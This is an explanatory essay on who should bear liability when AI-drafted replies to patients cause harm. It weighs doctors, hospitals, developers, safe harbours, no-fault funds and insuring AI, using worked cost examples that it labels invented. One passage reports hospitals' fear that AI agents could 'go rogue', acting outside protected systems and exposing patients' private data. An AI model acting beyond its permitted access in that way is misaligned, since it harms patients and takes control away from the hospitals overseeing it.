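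The case for protecting doctors is strongest when they can't see what went wrong. The AMA's example is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor might approve a sensible-looking draft about a patient's potassium without knowing that the software had used last year's blood test. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from clinical AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

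It made a similar objection to a 2022 federal proposal on discrimination by clinical algorithms. According to the AMA, the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination. Identifying it is hard for a doctor who has seen only the drafts for her own patients, because a pattern of worse advice for one group might show up only across thousands of messages.

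Fear of liability may also lead doctors to reject good advice from AI. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* describes a JAMA article in which Nicholson Price and colleagues warned that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they had already decided. A doctor who treated AI-drafted replies this way would delete a useful suggestion because it hadn't occurred to her. The AMA told the federal government in 2025 that liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The evidence for this is mixed, since British GPs who used chatbots feared lawsuits about as often as those who didn't.

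Disclosing error rates would help doctors decide what to check. If a developer had to publish how often its drafts missed drug interactions, a clinic could tell its staff to check replies about medication first. The AMA has also called for standards that could require AI tools to explain their recommendations and cite the evidence for them (Pierce, 2026, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). However, in the dermatology experiment, citations made physicians more likely to accept wrong answers.

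### Using a draft "as intended"

The protection for doctors depends on what "as intended" means. Developers intend drafting tools to be used by clinicians who read and correct each draft. The warfarin doctor barely looked at hers, so the new law probably wouldn't protect her. It would protect a doctor who checked the list but was misled because the software displayed an out-of-date version as current. But that doctor already has a good defence, because she acted reasonably. The new law might spare her months of litigation, but it would change the outcome of fewer cases than the AMA's proposal suggests.

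Vendors could narrow the protection further by instructing clinicians to verify every statement against the full record. Almost any doctor who missed an error would then have failed to use the tool as intended. A legislature could prevent this by defining the required check, such as reading the whole draft and opening the medication list before answering a question about drugs. If the law counted approving any draft as intended use, doctors would lose a legal reason to read drafts.

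The Federation of State Medical Boards would keep responsibility with clinicians. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), it compares AI to any other tool for diagnosis or treatment, whose conclusions the professional must check. But calling AI a tool doesn't settle who should pay for its mistakes. A surgeon is responsible for cutting in the wrong place, while the manufacturer is responsible if the scalpel snaps. A false sentence about an antibiotic in an AI's reply is more like a scalpel with a crack the surgeon could have seen, because either the maker or the user could have prevented the injury.

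### Hospitals and models they can't inspect

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify. A hospital can read its own prompts, but it can't see why a model's reply to a patient on warfarin described an antibiotic as safe. A developer that receives error reports from hundreds of hospitals could also notice a problem that each hospital might see only once in several years.

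A hospital can test a model without seeing inside it. For example, it could ask the tool 500 questions about drug interactions before switching it on, repeat them after every update, and count the wrong answers. The hospital also decides who may approve drafts and how many messages each nurse must clear, and a developer can do little if that leaves ten seconds per reply. Hospitals therefore have a good reason not to pay for flaws that testing wouldn't reveal, but a weaker reason not to pay for flaws they never looked for.

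AI agents worry hospitals more. According to Tanner, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control the agents and take responsibility for them. Hospitals fear that an agent could "go rogue", act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information. A hospital can limit the damage if it sets the agent's permissions, keeps its logs and can switch it off. If the AI company runs the agent and updates it without asking the hospital, the company has most of that power. Whichever side insists on controlling the agent has a weak case for making the other pay for its mistakes.

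*AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA published a framework for AI agents in mid-October, when there was no federal regulation. The framework's central principle is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and it uses four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing, according to *AMA* (Bruce, 2026). One way to apply that principle would be to let an agent book blood tests at first, and let it answer questions about warfarin unsupervised only after it had answered thousands of them well under supervision. Courts and insurers could then use the error rates from that supervised period.

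Under an older AMA policy quoted by Nashville Medical News, developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment "must accept this liability" when a system failure or misdiagnosis causes harm. The policy does not specify who should pay if a hospital sets up the agent badly.

### The developers' case

The developer of a drafting tool never meets the patient, whereas the doctor knows her, can telephone her, and decides whether to send the draft. A developer that had to pay for every harmful reply might restrict its tool to scheduling or withdraw it, which could harm patients. In the experiment with Indian eye surgeons, raters judged fewer answers harmful when the surgeons had started from AI drafts than when they had written alone. If the same is true of portal messages, restricting or withdrawing tools would lead to more injuries, and nobody could sue over an injury that an unavailable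 tool would have prevented.

Similarly, AdvaMed, the trade group for medical device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk, Bettelheim reports. That is reasonable for software that can do little harm, but a tool that answers questions about blood thinners is risky, so AdvaMed's own principle would justify monitoring it closely.

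Developers can also include the cost of liability in their prices. If hospitals refused to buy a tool at a price that covered the injuries it caused, the tool might not be worth having. This test is rough, because a hospital doesn't earn money from every injury that a good tool prevents, and so may undervalue the tool.

Courts could shift more of the cost to developers without new laws. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American judges are increasingly holding AI companies responsible for how their systems behave. The few medical decisions so far, such as the one in Alabama, are less clear.

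### A harder lawsuit for the patient

A law that protects doctors could leave an injured patient worse off, even if it lets her claim against someone else. The warfarin patient has a fairly simple case against her doctor, but Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, expects claims over AI products to be difficult. Patients may struggle to find out how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the AI caused the harm. The defendants may blame each other and have contracts that shift liability between them.

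These difficulties can keep a claim from being brought at all, because American injury lawyers usually collect a fee only if they win. Suppose the patient's injuries are worth $300,000 in damages, her lawyer would keep a third, and the lawyer must pay the expert witnesses whether or not she wins. These figures and those below are invented.

| Defendant | Chance of winning | Lawyer's expected fee | Cost of experts | Lawyer's expected result |
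|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | $50,000 | $30,000 | Gain of $20,000 |
| Developer | 30% | $30,000 | $120,000 | Loss of $90,000 |

A lawyer may take one patient's case and turn down another's, even when their injuries are the same. Mello lists the severity of the harm and the patient's attractiveness to lawyers among the factors that affect her chance of redress. A retired patient is at a disadvantage because she has no lost wages to claim.

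The insurance that the AMA wants developers to carry would help a patient collect damages only if she had already won her case. To help patients win, legislators could pair protection for doctors with rules like the EU's, which require developers to disclose evidence and let courts presume a defect. They could also let the patient claim from the hospital, and leave the hospital and the developer to divide the cost.

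### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that liability for an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whom lawyers call the least-cost avoider. If the developer can prevent an injury for $5,000 and the doctor for $30,000, making the developer liable gives it a reason to take the cheaper precaution.

The AMA's older policy comes close to this principle, because it assigns liability to whoever is best positioned to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told TechNation that in many cases this won't be the end user. But for AI drafts, whether the end user is best positioned depends on the numbers.

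Suppose clinicians use one company's tool to send ten million replies a year about drugs. After ordinary review, one reply in 10,000 still leads to an injury, at an average cost of $50,000. That makes 1,000 injuries and $50 million of harm a year. Clinicians could spend another 30 seconds per reply checking the patient's medicines, which at $3 a minute costs $1.50 per reply. Assume this check would prevent half of the injuries.

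The developer could instead run every draft through interaction-checking software for $3 million a year. Assume that this prevents 80% of the injuries but raises an alert on one reply in 20, and that each alert takes a clinician 30 seconds.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer review of every reply | $15 million | 500 | $30,000 |
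| Automatic check by the developer | $3.75 million | 800 | about $4,700 |
| Adding longer review to the automatic check | $15 million more | 100 more | $150,000 |

With these numbers, the developer is the least-cost avoider. Once its check is running, having clinicians spend longer reviewing every reply isn't worthwhile, because it costs $150,000 to prevent a $50,000 injury. Putting all the liability on clinicians would encourage this longer review anyway, because they can't install the check themselves.

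The answer flips if the developer is small. Longer review costs $30,000 per injury prevented no matter how many replies clinicians send, but the developer must pay its $3 million even if it has few customers. For *n* replies a year, the check costs:

cost per injury prevented = (3,000,000 + 0.075*n*) ÷ 0.00008*n*

Below about 1.3 million replies, the check costs more than $30,000 per injury prevented, so longer review is cheaper. At 200,000 replies, the check costs about $188,000 per injury prevented, nearly four times the cost of the injury.

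Longer review by clinicians can cost less than a software check when the software can't detect the problem. If another hospital prescribed a patient's warfarin, the check relies on the same incomplete medication list as the drafting tool. A clinician who asks the patient what else she takes can find a drug that appears on no list. At ten million replies, longer review costs less if the check prevents fewer than one in eight injuries.

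Clinicians can also prevent more injuries for the same money by spending extra time only on the riskiest replies. Suppose patients on blood thinners and other high-risk drugs account for 5% of the replies but half of the injuries. Spending 30 extra seconds on each of those replies would cost $750,000 and prevent 250 injuries, at $3,000 per injury. If the automatic check were already running, the extra time would prevent 50 more injuries, at $15,000 each. In that case, the developer should build the check and clinicians should review the riskiest replies more carefully. A law that made only one of them liable could mean that the other doesn't take a worthwhile precaution.

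It would matter less whom the law makes liable if hospitals facing large claims could easily pay the developer to add the check. But hundreds of hospitals would have to agree on how to share the cost, and most can't easily change record systems if the vendor refuses. An indemnification clause makes this worse when it returns the cost of injuries to customers who can't build the check themselves, which is a better argument against such clauses than their unfairness to doctors.

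### Making the health system pay

One reform would make the health system liable for any negligent reply sent through its portal and end lawsuits against individual clinicians. Lawyers call this enterprise liability. A study for the American Law Institute proposed it for hospitals in 1991, and the Clinton administration considered it in 1993 before dropping it. The NHS already works in much the same way.

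If the hospital were liable, the patient would have one defendant with enough money to pay her. She wouldn't need to know whether the mistake came from a hurried doctor or a bad prompt. The hospital could then pursue the developer, using better records and more expensive lawyers than the patient has. The hospital also has the widest choice of precautions, since it can require the vendor to add an automatic check, give staff more time and test them with planted errors.

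Enterprise liability fits small practices less well, because a practice with three doctors has little power over its vendor. Enterprise liability would also give large health systems another reason to control how doctors work. If patients still had to prove negligence, those harmed when everyone had been careful would get nothing.

If employers bore the liability, a doctor would have less reason to fear a lawsuit, and so perhaps less reason to read the AI's draft. This effect may be small, since few negligent injuries lead to claims and a doctor clearing her inbox may not be thinking about them. Her employer would have a stronger reason to make sure that she reads the drafts, and could check every week instead of waiting for an injury. But it would have to measure more than how long each draft stayed open, or doctors would learn to leave drafts open.

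### A safe harbour for documented review

A safe harbour protects people from liability if they follow specified steps. A state could offer one to doctors when the access log shows that they kept the AI's draft reply open long enough to read it and, for a question about drugs, opened the medication list. Maine tried a related idea in the 1990s, when it let doctors in a few specialties cite official guidelines in their defence, but they hardly ever did.

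This would give doctors a more immediate reason to open the draft than the remote chance of a lawsuit does, but less reason to think about it. A doctor could open the medication list, see the warfarin without considering it, approve the antibiotic and still be protected. The extra steps would also waste time on simple refill requests.

A safe harbour that depended on results would be better. For example, doctors could qualify if their clinic regularly caught 80% of planted errors. Testing each doctor would be fairer to the careful ones but less practical, because a hospital would need to plant 30 or more errors per doctor to reliably tell an 80% detection rate from a 60% one.

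Any safe harbour shifts the cost of some injuries to patients unless someone else remains liable. If the hospital still had to pay, the documented steps could protect the doctor without taking away the patient's compensation.

### Compensation without fault

A no-fault fund would pay patients harmed by AI-drafted replies whether or not anyone had been careless. New Zealand already compensates treatment injuries this way. The United States has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, which it finances with a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents.

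A levy on AI drafts could finance such a fund. In the example above, $50 million of injuries across ten million replies comes to $5 per reply, before administrative costs. If each developer paid according to the injuries its drafts caused, adding the automatic check would cut its levy to $1 per reply. That would save it $40 million a year, more than ten times the cost of the check. A flat levy wouldn't reward the developer for making its drafts safer.

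The fund would still have to decide whether the reply caused the injury, so a patient with an old ulcer might wait a long time for an answer. It would also treat similar patients differently. A patient whose doctor typed the bad advice would have to sue, while one who got the same advice from an AI draft could apply for payment. Lawyers would argue over whether heavily edited replies still counted as AI drafts, and patients couldn't apply if nobody had told them AI was involved.

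No-fault compensation removes most of a doctor's financial reason to read the AI's draft. Her conscience, her employer and her medical board would have to motivate her instead. But she might be more willing to report a dangerous draft she had sent by mistake, because the report wouldn't help anyone sue her. The developer could then fix the problem before it reached more patients.

### Licensing or insuring the AI

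The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* gives the answer, "Not AI", in the title. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March proposed model legislation to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and managing care. It also sought to prevent the federation of state medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". Doctors have an interest in this, since a licensed AI would compete with them, but they also have a good argument. The threat of losing a licence influences a doctor because she has a career to protect. Software has no career to protect, so a regulator would have to influence the company that owns it.

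A state could make insurance a condition of a licence, so that an insurer would compensate patients harmed by the software. The insurer would base the premium on measured error rates and could refuse to cover a drafting tool without an interaction check. Doctronic has already bought malpractice insurance, and Anderson said at a Newsweek conference that Utah was considering shared liability.

Insurers find it easier to cover accidents that happen independently, such as most car crashes. One faulty AI update could put the same bad advice into thousands of replies. An insurer would probably limit its total payments, so after a large failure patients might get only part of their compensation unless the developer or the government paid the rest.

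If the AI's insurer could recover money from a doctor for mistakes in replies she reviewed, she would have much the same reason to read the drafts as she does now. Otherwise, the insurer might require hospitals to prove that their clinicians review drafts properly, and the hospitals would pass that requirement on to her. If AI were licensed to answer patients alone, she would not see the replies before patients did.
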